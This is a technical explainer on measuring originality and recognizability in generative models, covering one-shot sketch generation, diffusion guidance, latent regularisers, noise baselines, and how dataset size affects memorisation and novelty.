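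This looks unavoidable in two dimensions, but the classifier for QuickDraw-FS represents each drawing with 128 numbers, and distance behaves differently in 128 dimensions.

Put two exemplars at distance 2 from each other. The nearest-exemplar rule puts the boundary halfway, so a sample changes category when it has moved more than 1 unit towards the rival exemplar. Now place a sample at distance $r$ from its own exemplar in a random direction. If $\theta$ is the angle between that direction and the line to the rival, the sample has moved $r\cos\theta$ towards the rival, and the classifier gets it wrong when

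$$\cos\theta > \frac{1}{r}$$

For $r=2$ this means an angle of less than 60 degrees. In two dimensions, the sample can go wrong by up to 60 degrees on either side of the line, which is 120 degrees out of 360, or 33%. In three dimensions, the bad directions form a cap on a sphere, and the cap covers 25% of the surface. The share goes on shrinking as dimensions are added:

| Distance from own exemplar | Errors in 2 dimensions | Errors in 3 dimensions | Errors in 128 dimensions |
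|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | about one in a billion |
| 5 | 44% | 40% | 1% |
| 10 | 47% | 45% | 13% |

In 128 dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given line. A sample at distance 2 typically moves about $2/\sqrt{128} = 0.18$ units towards or away from the rival. At distance 10 it moves about 0.88 units, which can bring it close enough to the boundary for errors to become common.

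These figures are for one rival, and the real test has 19. If all 19 are at distance 2 and in perpendicular directions, a sample has 19 chances to cross a boundary. The error rate at distance 5 rises from 1% to about 20%, and at distance 10 from 13% to about 93%. In many dimensions, samples can therefore vary randomly with little loss of recognizability, but only up to a certain distance, which is shorter when more rivals are nearby.

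A model's variation need not be random, though. If the model moves its samples only perpendicular to the lines that connect its exemplar to the rivals, none will be misclassified, however far they move. If it moves them only along one of those lines, equally often in both directions, half will be misclassified once they are more than 1 unit from the exemplar.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out the general theory for classifiers of this kind. The error depends on how far apart the two classes are, how their sizes compare, how many independent directions each class varies in, and how much of that variation points along the line between the classes. If each exemplar is exactly at the centre of its class, their formula reduces to

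$$\text{error} = H\!\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the exemplars, $s$ is the standard deviation of the samples along the line between them, and $H(x)$ is the chance that a bell-curve variable exceeds its mean by more than $x$ standard deviations. The total spread of the samples doesn't appear in it.

Take three models whose samples are all at a typical distance of 10 from the exemplar, with the rival at distance 2:

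| Share of the squared spread that lies along the line to the rival | $s$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.08% |
| 0.78% (an equal share for each of 128 directions) | 0.88 | 13% |
| 4% | 2.0 | 31% |

If the two scores used the same feature space, these models would have the same originality but very different recognizability. A generalization curve therefore measures both how far a model varies and in which directions.

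### Evidence from real images

The formula depends on real categories behaving like tidy clouds of points, and it has done well in tests. Sorscher and colleagues used it to predict how well a network would tell apart pairs of 1,000 photographic categories that were absent from its training. The network's average accuracy was 92.0% with one example per category and 98.6% with five, and the formula accounted for which pairs were harder. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025) used brain scans of people looking at photographs as the features in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, and the formula again predicted the errors accurately.

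In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) give the most direct test of whether classification errors come from the direction or the size of the variation within a class. They took the features that DINOv3, a large vision network, gives to ImageNet photographs and assigned each photograph to the class whose average it matched best, which was right 85.5% of the time. They then randomly rotated each class's photographs around the class average in feature space. This left the averages fixed and kept every photograph at the same distance from its class average, but accuracy rose to 100%. The errors had therefore come from the direction of the variation rather than its size.

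Distance alone predicted accuracy poorly in their data. Among 89 classes with almost the same average spread, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. Only a few directions were harmful. For a typical class, the same rival class was the closest competitor for more than half of the photographs, and accuracy against only the six strongest rivals was within three points of accuracy against all 999.

This is a problem for Boutin's classifier, which chooses among only 20 categories. If the 19 rivals are drawn at random from the other 114 test concepts, a concept's strongest rival is absent from five out of six tests. A model could vary its drawings towards that rival, usually without lowering its recognizability score.

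This only partly refutes the claim that the trade-off is inherent. Avidan and colleagues rotated lists of numbers, not photographs, and a rotated list may not correspond to any picture that exists. Real leopards vary in ways that make some of them look like jaguars, one of the rivals the researchers found for that class. So a model that draws natural variations will probably lose some recognizability as it moves outwards. How much it loses depends on the model, and one that has learned which features define a category can vary the others with less loss.

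The curve is also harder to interpret because its two axes come from different networks. SimCLR measures how much a drawing has changed, and the Prototypical Network determines whether it is still recognizable. A change that is large in SimCLR's features but small in the Prototypical Network's raises a model's originality score with little loss of recognizability. The two networks' originality scores agree only moderately, so such changes are possible. A flat curve could therefore mean that a model varies the right features, or that it makes changes of this kind.

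### The 2023 curves

Boutin and colleagues plotted curves for people and for three diffusion models: an unguided model, a guided model with a guidance scale of 1, and the few-shot model. Each model has 12 to 13 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

The few-shot model's drawings are the most recognizable and the least original. Its curve starts at nearly 100% recognizability at an originality of about 0.25, then falls sharply. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that its drawings tend to move away from the exemplar in the same direction, as its low slope in the earlier comparison with diversity suggested. If that direction leads towards a competing category, many drawings would cross the boundary together.

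The plain model covers the widest range, with originality from 0.40 to 1.15 and recognizability from 97% down to 70%. The guided model's drawings are less original and more recognizable. At an originality of 0.75, the three curves compare as follows:

| Source of the drawings | Recognizability | Errors per 100 drawings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 4 |
| Guided diffusion model | about 92% | about 8 |
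| Plain diffusion model | 87% | 13 |

At this distance from the exemplar, the classifier fails on the plain model's drawings about three times as often as on people's, and on the guided model's about twice as often. Above an originality of 0.53, people's drawings are more recognizable than those of any model at the same originality. Below that, at least one model matches or beats them. The paper concludes that the guided model comes closest to the human curve, but that no model matched people at being original and recognizable at the same time.

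The 0.53 is less precise than it looks because it is where two fitted curves cross at a shallow angle, so small errors in either curve can shift it. If the guided model is the last one that people overtake, their lead over it grows from zero at 0.53 to 4 points at 0.75, an average of about 18 points per unit of originality. An error of half a point in either curve would then move the crossing by about 0.03, or by more if the gap opens slowly at first.

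People also have an advantage because the filtering of QuickDraw-FS probably removed some of the least recognizable human drawings, and nobody filtered the models' samples. This could explain part of the human lead at high originality, where the filtering would remove the most drawings. Applying the same filter to the models' samples and plotting the curves again would test this.

### Height, range and slope

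The most useful comparison between two models is the height of their curves at the same originality, because this holds the distance from the exemplar fixed. The comparison is valid only where both models have samples. The polynomial gives a value for the few-shot model at an originality of 1.15, but that value means nothing if the model has no drawings near there.

Even within the shared range, the same originality can be typical for one model and extreme for another. An originality of 0.75 is near the middle of the plain model's range, but a less original model may reach it only in the most original tenth of its drawings. Comparing the two at 0.75 fairly shows what each can do at that originality, but not how often each does it.

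The range shows how widely a model's drawings vary in originality when nothing steers them towards a particular level. A wide range isn't good or bad in itself, since the plain model has the widest range but also the worst drawings at the far end. Because every bin has the same number of drawings, the spacing of the ten points also shows where a model's output is concentrated. The plain model's distribution has a long tail towards high originality, so a long stretch of its curve on the right probably rests on two or three bins, which the smooth line hides. In the plot that compares guidance scales, the paper leaves out the points to make the lines easier to read.

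The slope is how many points of recognizability a model loses for each step away from the exemplar. Pairing the ends of the plain model's ranges gives a recognizability of 97% at an originality of 0.40, 87% at 0.75 and 70% at 1.15. The model loses about 2.9 points per 0.1 of originality over the first stretch and about 4.3 over the second, so the loss speeds up as originality increases. A steep slope means that a model's variation moves towards rival categories, while a flat one means that it mostly varies features that don't define the category. The slope has to be read together with the curve's height, because a flat curve at 60% is still bad.

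### What one averaged point loses

Before introducing the curves, Boutin and colleagues plotted each model as a single point, its diversity and recognizability averaged over all the test concepts. The three diffusion models were all close to people on that plot, and the researchers concluded that diffusion models best approximated human drawing. The curves then showed large differences between the three. One draws near-copies of the exemplar, one goes far from it and often fails, and the third is in between.

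An average can also misrepresent how a model performs. A model that made half its drawings at each end of the plain model's curve would have an average originality of 0.78 and an average recognizability of 83.5%. At that originality, the plain model's curve is at about 86%, so the average is below the curve even though every drawing is on it. This happens whenever a curve bends downwards.

Conversely, two models with identical curves can have different averages. If one model makes most of its drawings close to the exemplar and the other makes most of them far away, the first will look more recognizable and the second more original, even though their drawings are equally recognizable at any given distance. A plot of averages therefore doesn't show whether a change to a model has improved its drawings or just moved it along the same curve.

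In 2024 Boutin and colleagues nevertheless went back to one averaged point per model, which made it easier to compare many versions of a model by their distance from the human point. The curves in their plots each join different models, trained with increasing amounts of an added constraint. A generalization curve describes samples from one model, so the two kinds of curve can't be compared even though their axes have the same names. If a single number is needed, the average height of the generalization curve over a range of originality that every model covers would lose less information than an averaged point.

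### A baseline made of noise

Any method that changes an exemplar has a generalization curve, even one that has learned nothing. For example, a drawing remains recognizable after a little random noise is added to it, but not after enough noise is added. Sorting these noisy drawings by originality gives a curve that starts near 100% recognizability and then falls, much like a diffusion model's.

The geometric example suggests that adding noise to drawings could produce quite a good curve. If noise pushes a drawing in a random direction in feature space, the classifier will still recognize it even when the noise is large, because random directions in 128 dimensions rarely lead towards a rival concept. To show that a model has learned how a concept can vary, its curve therefore has to be higher than the one produced by adding noise. The 2023 paper compares its models with people and with each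 other, but not with a noise baseline.

Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, ran this control on generators that produce neural networks instead of images. A network's weights are the numbers that determine what it does. These generators train on the weights of many trained networks and then produce the weights of a new one. Earlier work had judged the generators by whether the new networks performed well. The new networks did perform well, but so would a copy of a good network.

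To measure how new a generated classifier is, the researchers compare its mistakes with those of the training networks. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the sets of test images that two networks get wrong, their similarity is

$$\frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_1 \cup I_2|}$$

If two networks each misclassify 100 images, and 80 of those images are the same, their similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. A generated network's score is its highest similarity to any training network, so a lower score means more novelty.

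For the baseline, they add random noise to the weights of training networks. They adjust the amount of noise until the noisy networks are about as novel as the generated ones, then compare accuracy. This is the same as comparing the heights of two curves at one point on the horizontal axis. They do this for four generators. For HyperDiffusion, whose networks each encode the 3D shape of an aeroplane, they use distances between shapes in place of accuracy and shared mistakes.

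| Generator | Distance from a training network to the nearest other one | Distance from a generated network to the nearest training network | Result against added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.1 | No better |
| G.pt | 3.6 | 2.3 | No better |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 | No better |
| p-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 | Better |

The distances are between lists of weights and can't be compared from one row to the next. For the first three generators, the generated networks are closer to a training network than the training networks are to each other, which points to copying. Zeng and colleagues found that the noisy networks often did as well as the generated ones at the same novelty, and sometimes better.

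The fourth generator, p-diff, beat the noise baseline, and its networks were even more accurate than the ones it had trained on. The researchers noticed that the weights it generated tended to be close to the average of the training weights, and averaging several versions of a network is a known way to improve accuracy. So they made a second baseline by averaging 16 randomly chosen training networks, and a third by drawing each weight from a bell curve fitted to that weight's values in the training networks. Both matched p-diff in accuracy and novelty.

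The p-diff result also shows how the training set can inflate a novelty score. Its training networks were snapshots from consecutive steps of a single training run, so they were nearly identical, with an average distance of 0.3 between each network and its nearest neighbor. The generated networks' distance of 5.4 looks large by comparison. But among 20 networks trained from scratch, the average distance to the nearest neighbor was 44.1.

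A baseline for drawings would add noise to the exemplar if the curve is plotted against originality, and to the training drawings if it is plotted against novelty. Random specks would probably confuse a classifier that has only seen clean lines, so almost any model would beat that baseline. Bending the strokes at random would be a harder test, and so would blending the exemplar with a similar training drawing, which is the counterpart of averaging networks. A model should have to beat the highest of these curves, because p-diff looked impressive until the researchers tried a second baseline. For QuickDraw-FS, each baseline would take 57,500 altered drawings and no new training, since both critic networks already exist.

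## What moves a model towards originality or recognizability

Many settings make a model's drawings more original or more recognizable, but most improve one score while lowering the other. These settings move the model along its generalization curve. A few raise the curve itself, so drawings at the same distance from the exemplar become easier to recognize.

Changing a model's settings may trade recognizability for originality along the same curve, or it may make drawings more recognizable at the same level of originality. Only a comparison at equal originality can distinguish the two, and most published results on these settings are averages over all of a model's drawings.

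### The type of model

In 2022 Boutin and colleagues compared GANs with variational autoencoders, or VAEs. A VAE learns to compress each training image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and to rebuild the image from it. It draws a new image by decoding a random code. The researchers tested two models of each type, all with 6 to 7 million parameters, on Omniglot. The GANs drew recognizable characters that varied little. The VAEs' drawings varied more, but the classifier recognized fewer of them.

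They attribute this to how each type of model learns. A GAN's generator gets feedback only on images it has produced. If it never draws some rare variation, little in training pushes it to start, so it can concentrate on the common ones, which is called mode dropping. VAE training raises the probability of every training image and heavily penalises giving any one of them almost no probability. The VAE therefore spreads its probability widely, including over gaps where there are no real images, which is called over-generalisation.

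In a toy version, each image has one pixel, half the images are −1 and half are +1, and the model can only draw from a single bell curve. The curve that makes the data most probable is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. About 38% of its samples land within 0.5 of zero, where there are no real images. A narrow curve at +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, produces only realistic samples but misses half the data. The average log-probability of the training images is −1.4 under the wide curve and −98.6 under the narrow one. Training a VAE would never produce the narrow curve, but training a GAN can produce something like it. Real models' distributions can have many peaks, so both failures are milder in practice.

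The 2023 paper added diffusion models and the QuickDraw-FS dataset. Its plots cover 1,320 models on Omniglot and 1,212 on QuickDraw-FS, though the Omniglot total counts 64 guided networks five times each, once for each guidance scale. GANs were again the least varied. The VAEs were less recognizable on QuickDraw-FS, the harder dataset, where one fell from 86% to 78% and the other from 74% to 61%. The GANs and diffusion models lost less.

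At equal size, the diffusion models' drawings were more recognizable than those of the GANs or VAEs. They were also more diverse than the GANs' drawings but less diverse than the VAEs', so the averages don't show whether diffusion models are better than VAEs or just less varied. The diffusion models were also the closest to people on both datasets. Boutin and colleagues suggest that diffusion models have an easier task, because they learn the small step between two levels of noise, while a GAN or VAE learns the whole path from noise to image. They didn't test this explanation.

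Design details within a model type matter less. In the 2022 tests, a GAN with extra connections running directly from its early layers to its late ones made slightly more recognizable and slightly less diverse drawings than the other GAN, which had as many parameters. Changing the size of the latent code had no consistent effect on any of the four models.

### Context and compression in VAEs

One of the VAEs, the Neural Statistician, trains on several drawings of a concept at once. A separate network condenses this "context set" into a summary, which the model uses when it draws. At test time the context set is the exemplar alone. Boutin and colleagues raised the number of training drawings in the set from 2 to 20, which adds no parameters. Diversity halved, from 2.4 to 1.2, and recognizability rose from 53% to 96%. (The diversity figures are raw distances, so they can't be compared with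 the normalised ones from QuickDraw-FS.)

The number of drawings had the largest effect of any setting in the study. With only two drawings, the network can't easily distinguish the similarities that define the concept from coincidences, which mostly disappear with 20. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that an ideal statistical learner with few examples overestimates how much a category varies.

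Each increase in context moved the model up and to the left on the plot, making its drawings more recognizable but less diverse. This looks like a tradeoff, but the first increases were very useful because diversity has little value when 47% of a model's drawings are unrecognizable.

The other VAE builds its image step by step, attending to one patch at a time. When the researchers raised the number of steps from 20 to 90, recognizability was highest and diversity lowest at 60 steps. The model moved out and back along nearly the same line, over a much shorter distance than the Neural Statistician.

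They also varied β, the weight on compression in the VAE's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding image $x$ from its code $z$. The second measures how far the codes for that image, $q(z|x)$, are from a fixed bell curve, $p(z)$. If they matched the bell curve exactly, the code would carry no information about the image. A high β therefore limits how much information the code carries. It also encourages the model to put different causes of variation, such as slant and size, in separate parts of the code.

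Diversity fell steadily as β rose in both VAEs. Recognizability rose until β reached about 2.5 in the step-by-step model and 3 in the Neural Statistician, then fell, so raising β past these values made both scores worse. The most human-like VAE in the study had 20 context drawings and a β of 2.5, and its scores came close to the human scores on Omniglot.

### Guidance

A diffusion model has a control that needs no retraining. The guidance scale γ sets how strongly the sampler amplifies what is particular to the exemplar. In terms of probability, it aims at

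$$p_\gamma(x|y) \propto p(x)\,p(y|x)^{1+\gamma}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing $x$ in general and $p(y|x)$ is how well it fits exemplar $y$. Raising the second factor to a power widens the gaps between good fits and poor ones. Suppose a near-copy, an ordinary variation and an unusual variation are equally common in general, with fits of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3:

| Guidance scale | Near-copy | Ordinary variation | Unusual variation |
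|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 1 | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| 2 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| 5 | 92% | 8% | 0.1% |

Real samplers follow this formula only approximately. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the same effect in text-to-image models, where guidance concentrates probability around the dominant modes. The images are sharper and fit the prompt better, but rarer kinds of image disappear.

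Boutin and colleagues compared generalization curves at several guidance scales on QuickDraw-FS:

| Guidance scale | Originality | Recognizability | Recognizability at originality 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 to 1.15 | 70% to 97% | 87% |
| 1 | narrower than at 0 | narrower than at 0 | about 92% |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 97% to 100% | about 97% |

The last figure in the table comes from pairing the most original drawings at γ=2 with the lowest recognizability, as a falling curve implies.

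Higher guidance makes the drawings less original and more recognizable on average, as a slide along the curve would, but it also raises the curve. The last column shows that drawings at the same distance from the exemplar become easier to recognize. This is probably because guidance removes drawings that changed in ways the exemplar makes improbable and keeps equally distant ones that changed in harmless ways.

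The model's 97% recognizability at γ=2 would match people, who reach 96% at the same originality. This comparison is generous to the model because the published ranges are rounded and an originality of 0.75 is the extreme end of its output. The researchers call the match with people good only at originality below 0.6.

At γ=2, the model produces hardly any drawings with originality above 0.75, so getting more originality means lowering γ, which gives a lower recognizability curve. The researchers also traced the best curve that guidance can give by picking the guidance scale with the highest recognizability at each level of originality. That curve still drops steeply, and no setting they tried reached the recognizability of people's drawings at high originality.

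Guidance does not improve every sample. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) reports 10,000 trials at each of many guidance scales from 0.01 to 10, with a classifier scoring each image with and without guidance. At every scale, guidance lowered the classifier's probability of the intended class for some images. According to the paper's theory, guidance improves samples on average, in the sense that it lowers the mean of one divided by that probability.

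This average of reciprocal class probabilities depends mostly on the worst images. If two images have class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reciprocals are 1.1 and 10, and their average is 5.6. If guidance changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.3, the average falls to 2.3, even though the first image's probability fell. This fits the sketch results, where guidance helped most at the high-originality end, which has the least recognizable drawings.

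Strong guidance can also push a model towards a wrong answer. *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026) tests prompts that combine conditions, such as "red or yellow". As the guidance weight rose, the images met the conditions more often but visibly varied less. A baseline that mixes the two conditions in fixed proportions tended to blend them, producing orange objects. This also reduces variety, because the samples collapse onto a compromise between the modes instead of onto one of them.

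### Getting variety back

Several recent methods try to keep the benefits of guidance without losing variety, and some do this by adjusting the noise that the sampler starts from. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* uses the model's one-step prediction of the finished image from pure noise, which already contains the rough layout, main colours and positions of objects. The method computes these predictions for a whole batch and adjusts the starting noise to make them differ from each other, before the compute-intensive part of sampling begins.

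*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) also changes the starting noise. Its researchers ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 with guidance weights from 3.5 to 7.5 and measured variety with three scores, including recall and the Vendi score. Recall estimates how much of the range of real images the samples cover. The Vendi score estimates the number of effectively different images in a set (1 if all are identical). Recall and the Vendi score fell as guidance rose, but all three scores were higher with the new starting noise at every weight.

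This result doesn't prove that the method raises the curve. It compares the two versions at equal guidance weight, and a method that weakened the effect of guidance would also give more variety at each weight. Proving it would require showing more variety at equal image quality.

*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) compares three ways of steering a diffusion model towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class, with 2,048 samples per class. The paper's own method had the highest accuracy and the highest recall. Its recall was 22% higher, in relative terms, than that of one of the other methods, and slightly higher than that of the second, which had a recall of 0.43 and an accuracy of 86%. Because the method did better on both measures, it did not gain on one by losing on the other, at least at the settings compared.

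But none of this shows that the images are new, since a model that copied its whole training set would have close to perfect recall. Recall is also measured over a whole class, whereas originality is the distance from one exemplar. No study seems to have tried these methods on one-shot drawing, although changing the starting noise should be easy there because a small model can draw hundreds of sketches with little compute.

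### Shaping the latent space

In 2024 Boutin and colleagues kept the guidance scale at 1 and changed the space in which the diffusion model works. They used latent diffusion models, which have two stages. An autoencoder first learns to compress each QuickDraw-FS drawing into 128 numbers and rebuild it, and then a diffusion model learns to generate those 128 numbers. The autoencoder's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

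The extra term is a regulariser, which rewards codes with some chosen property, and β is its weight. The researchers tried six regularisers and trained the diffusion stage in the same way each time, so differences in the drawings come from the codes:

| Regulariser | What it rewards | Best weight β | Smallest distance to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype-based | Codes close to that of their own exemplar | 500 | 0.04 |
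| Barlow | Features that survive alterations and don't repeat each other | 30 | 0.08 |
| SimCLR | Similar codes for two altered copies of one drawing | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Classification | Codes from which a simple classifier can read the training category | 5 | 0.15 |
| KL | Codes that follow a bell curve, as in a VAE | – | – |
| Vector quantisation | Codes built from a fixed list of entries | – | – |

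The distance is measured on a plot of recognizability against originality, with originality rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If recognizability is a fraction, a distance of 0.04 is at most 4 percentage points of recognizability or 4% of the originality range. KL and vector quantisation, the standard regularisers for large image generators, helped little here. At best, models using them matched the recognizability of a diffusion model working directly on pixels and barely exceeded that of a latent model with no regulariser.

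Barlow is the least familiar of the six. It makes two altered copies of every drawing in a batch and computes $C_{ij}$, the correlation across the batch between feature $i$ of the first copies and feature $j$ of the second. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Barlow}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is zero when each feature has the same value, up to scale, for both copies. The second is zero when different features are uncorrelated, so none of the 128 numbers repeats information in another. The first sum has 128 terms and the second has 16,256, which is why λ is only 0.005. SimCLR compares drawings with each other, while Barlow compares features. The researchers think Barlow did better because separate features transfer well to new categories.

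All six regularisers gave curves of a similar shape. As β increased, recognizability rose and originality fell (except with vector quantisation, where originality didn't fall), but past some point the trend reversed. The reversal probably doesn't reflect better variety, because a very strong regulariser makes the autoencoder rebuild drawings less accurately, and damaged drawings are also far from the exemplar.

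The ranking of the regularisers is less certain than it appears in the table. Each distance is the smallest over all the weights tried, and the researchers tried 24 weights for the prototype-based regulariser and 14 for SimCLR, so the prototype-based one had more chances to come close to people. Its best weight, 500, was the largest they tried, so a larger one might do better. It may also have an advantage because it resembles the loss used to train the classifier. None of these problems seems large enough to explain the threefold gap between 0.04 and 0.12, but the order in the middle of the ranking could change.

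Adding the prototype-based loss to another regulariser helped in two of the four cases tested. Its combinations with Barlow and with KL produced more recognizable drawings than either loss alone and were the most human-like, but there was little or no gain from combining it with SimCLR or vector quantisation. The researchers' explanation is that grouping drawings around their exemplars works best in a space where the features are already separate.

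The comparison between combinations may not be fair, though. In each pair, the researchers fixed one weight and varied only the prototype-based one. They fixed Barlow at 30, its best value, but SimCLR at 1, 100 times its best value. SimCLR might have combined better at 0.01. But a poor weight doesn't always spoil the combination, since KL combined well even though its weight was also far from the value that gave the highest recognizability on its own.

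It is still unclear whether the regularisers raise the curve, because the 2024 plots show only averages. Splitting the best models' drawings into ten bins, as in 2023, would settle this without any new training.

### Noise and temperature during sampling

The amount of randomness during sampling also affects the trade-off, though recent work on it uses other measures. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy, a network that chooses how much fresh noise to add at each sampling step. The researchers tried two training losses, the KL divergence and its reverse, which swaps the two distributions being compared. The policy trained with reverse KL, which mainly penalises unrealistic samples, added less noise near the end of sampling than the one trained with ordinary KL, which mainly penalises missing kinds of images. This is the same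 contrast as between GANs and VAEs, but within a single diffusion model.

They also varied the policy's temperature, which makes its choices more random as it rises. On CIFAR-10, a higher temperature improved recall but worsened FID. The best combination of recall and precision (the share of samples that look real) came near the temperature used in training, and moving far from it mainly raised one and lowered the other.

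The same pattern appears in molecule generation. *MolHIT* (2026) uses top-p sampling, which limits each choice to the most probable options whose probabilities add up to $p$. If four options have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a $p$ of 0.8 leaves the first two. On a standard set of drug-like molecules, lowering $p$ from 1.0 to 0.8 improved the quality of the generated molecules but made their core structures less novel. Below 0.8, both quality and diversity dropped sharply, much as both scores fell in the VAEs when β went past its peak.

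Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed figures, in *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis*. They trained a latent diffusion model on QM9, a nearly complete collection of one kind of small molecule. They measured novelty as the share of generated molecules absent from the training set, and fidelity by the Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD), which applies the idea of FID to features of molecules. A lower FCD means higher fidelity. This is the same kind of trade-off as the one between originality and recognizability, but the measures differ because there is no exemplar or classifier.

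They used one trained model and changed two numbers at sampling time. One multiplies the random code from which sampling starts, and the other, a temperature, rescales the predicted score function. QED in the table is a measure of how drug-like a molecule is, from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Novelty | FCD | QED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 35.8% | 4.22 | 0.470 |
| Starting noise × 1.3 | 51.7% | 5.19 | 0.457 |
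| Starting noise × 1.5 | 61.3% | 5.90 | 0.448 |
| Starting noise × 2.0 | 80.7% | 6.66 | 0.419 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 62.0% | 5.43 | 0.448 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 82.8% | 6.20 | 0.418 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 97.7% | 9.61 | 0.324 |

Multiplying the noise by 1.3 puts nearly all starting codes outside the range the model trained on. In 128 dimensions, a random starting code has a length of about 11.3, and hardly any differ from this by more than 2. The enlarged codes have a length of about 14.7.

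The first step's effect on quality is hard to judge, because real molecules from the dataset have an FCD of 5.05 on the same test. The unchanged model already scores better than that, and at 1.3 it scores only slightly worse, so by this measure novelty rises from 35.8% to 51.7% with almost no loss of quality. Larger changes clearly reduce quality. The researchers also write molecules in a notation in which every string is a valid molecule, so even near-random output would count as valid and novel. The falling QED is a sign that the extra novelty comes partly from odd molecules.

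Temperature is a better control than noise. Temperature 1.1 gives about the same novelty as noise × 1.5 with a lower FCD (5.43 instead of 5.90), and temperature 1.2 beats noise × 2.0 by a similar margin. These results come from a single random seed, but the FCD stayed between 4.14 and 4.44 when the number of sampling steps changed, so the gaps of nearly 0.5 are probably real.

On QM9, the diffusion model with starting noise and temperature both set to 1.2 had better novelty and FCD than two older types of model, a VAE and a GAN. Its novelty was 91.8% at an FCD of 7.19, compared with 88.9% at 7.43 for the VAE and 74.6% at 7.80 for the GAN. But its molecules were less drug-like, with a QED of 0.388, compared with 0.439 for the VAE and 0.474 for the GAN.

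## How dataset size and training time change novelty and fidelity

The molecule experiment changed the output of an already trained model. How much a model copies also depends on how many items it trained on and for how long. Majhi and Bagchi's small model, for example, mostly copied when it trained on 100 photographs, but they found no copies when it trained for the same number of steps on 2,000.

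### Two models, the same images

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2026, first released in 2023), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave two separately trained models the same 10,000 starting noises. As in the probability flow distance, each starting noise led to exactly one image. They counted how often the two models' images from the same noise had an SSCD similarity above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the models agreed closely when both had trained on a very small set, less closely for medium-sized sets, and closely again for large ones.

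With small training sets, the models agree because they are both copying, and their images closely matched those of a perfect copier. With large sets, the images are new but the models still agree. Among seven models that differed in architecture, training and sampling method, every pair produced matching images for at least 70% of the noise inputs. GANs and VAEs did not agree in this way.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with enough data learn the same underlying distribution. The agreement between the seven models is weak evidence for this, because they all trained on the same photographs and could depend on them in the same way without copying any. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained a new model on images generated by another, and the two agreed on 80% of the noises, although the new model had not trained on the original photographs.

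They also found that pretraining on a different dataset can reduce copying when data are scarce. A model trained on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned in only some of its layers on a small set of CIFAR-10 images, produced more new images than a model trained from scratch on the small set.

### A sharp rise in novelty

The change can happen over a narrow range of dataset sizes. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, Pan and Kern (2026) trained networks on between 64 and 32,768 simulated maps of hydrogen gas in the universe. They counted a generated map as novel if its similarity to the nearest training map was below a cut-off, which they set so that 5% of the training maps would fail the same test when compared with each other.

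| Training maps | Novel samples, medium network | Novel samples, large network |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 33.8% | 17.4% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 83.6% |

The larger network needed more data to stop copying. Training time also contributed to the jump, because every network trained for 200,000 steps with 32 maps per step. A network with 512 training maps therefore processed each one 12,500 times, compared with about 195 times for a network with 32,768. Pan and Kern acknowledge that where the jump occurs depends partly on this choice.

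As the training set grew, the samples became more novel, but their fidelity fell before it improved. With 64 or 256 maps, the samples were near-copies, and their power spectrum (how strongly the gas varies at each scale) matched that of the real maps well. With 1,024 maps, the medium network's samples were all novel, but the match was worse. The match improved again with 4,096 maps or more.

Pan and Kern also tested whether generated maps could replace simulations in a measurement. They used a model to generate 64 maps of a universe with a requested density of matter, then used a separate network to estimate the density from each map. The middle 68% of the estimates should contain the requested density about 22 times in 32.

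| Source of the maps | Requested density inside the interval |
|---|---|
| Model with 64 training maps | 9 of 32 |
| Model with 1,024 training maps | 15 of 32 |
| Model with 4,096 training maps | 25 of 32 |
| Model with 32,768 training maps | 24 of 32 |
| Real simulations | 27 of 32 |

The copying model's estimates were right on average, but its 64 maps were near-copies of the same training map, so the intervals were about 2.5 times too narrow. The model with 1,024 maps failed because its maps, though new, lacked about a third of the large-scale variation. These results cover one kind of map and one physical quantity, with a single training set at each size.

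### Marion and Wu's experiment

Marion and Wu followed the change during training instead of comparing finished models. They trained U-Nets, a common type of image network, on the first 2,048 to 16,384 images of CIFAR-10 and kept 5,120 other images for testing. They also varied the network's size from 3 million to 201 million parameters, the batch size from 16 to 128, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They needed small datasets because the networks would take impractically long to memorise larger ones.

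During training they tracked the loss on training and test images, the memorised fraction (with an SSCD cut-off of 0.6), and two distances between sets of images, FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets of features onto many lines and measures how far the points on each line would have to move to match. They computed both distances separately against the training images and the test images.

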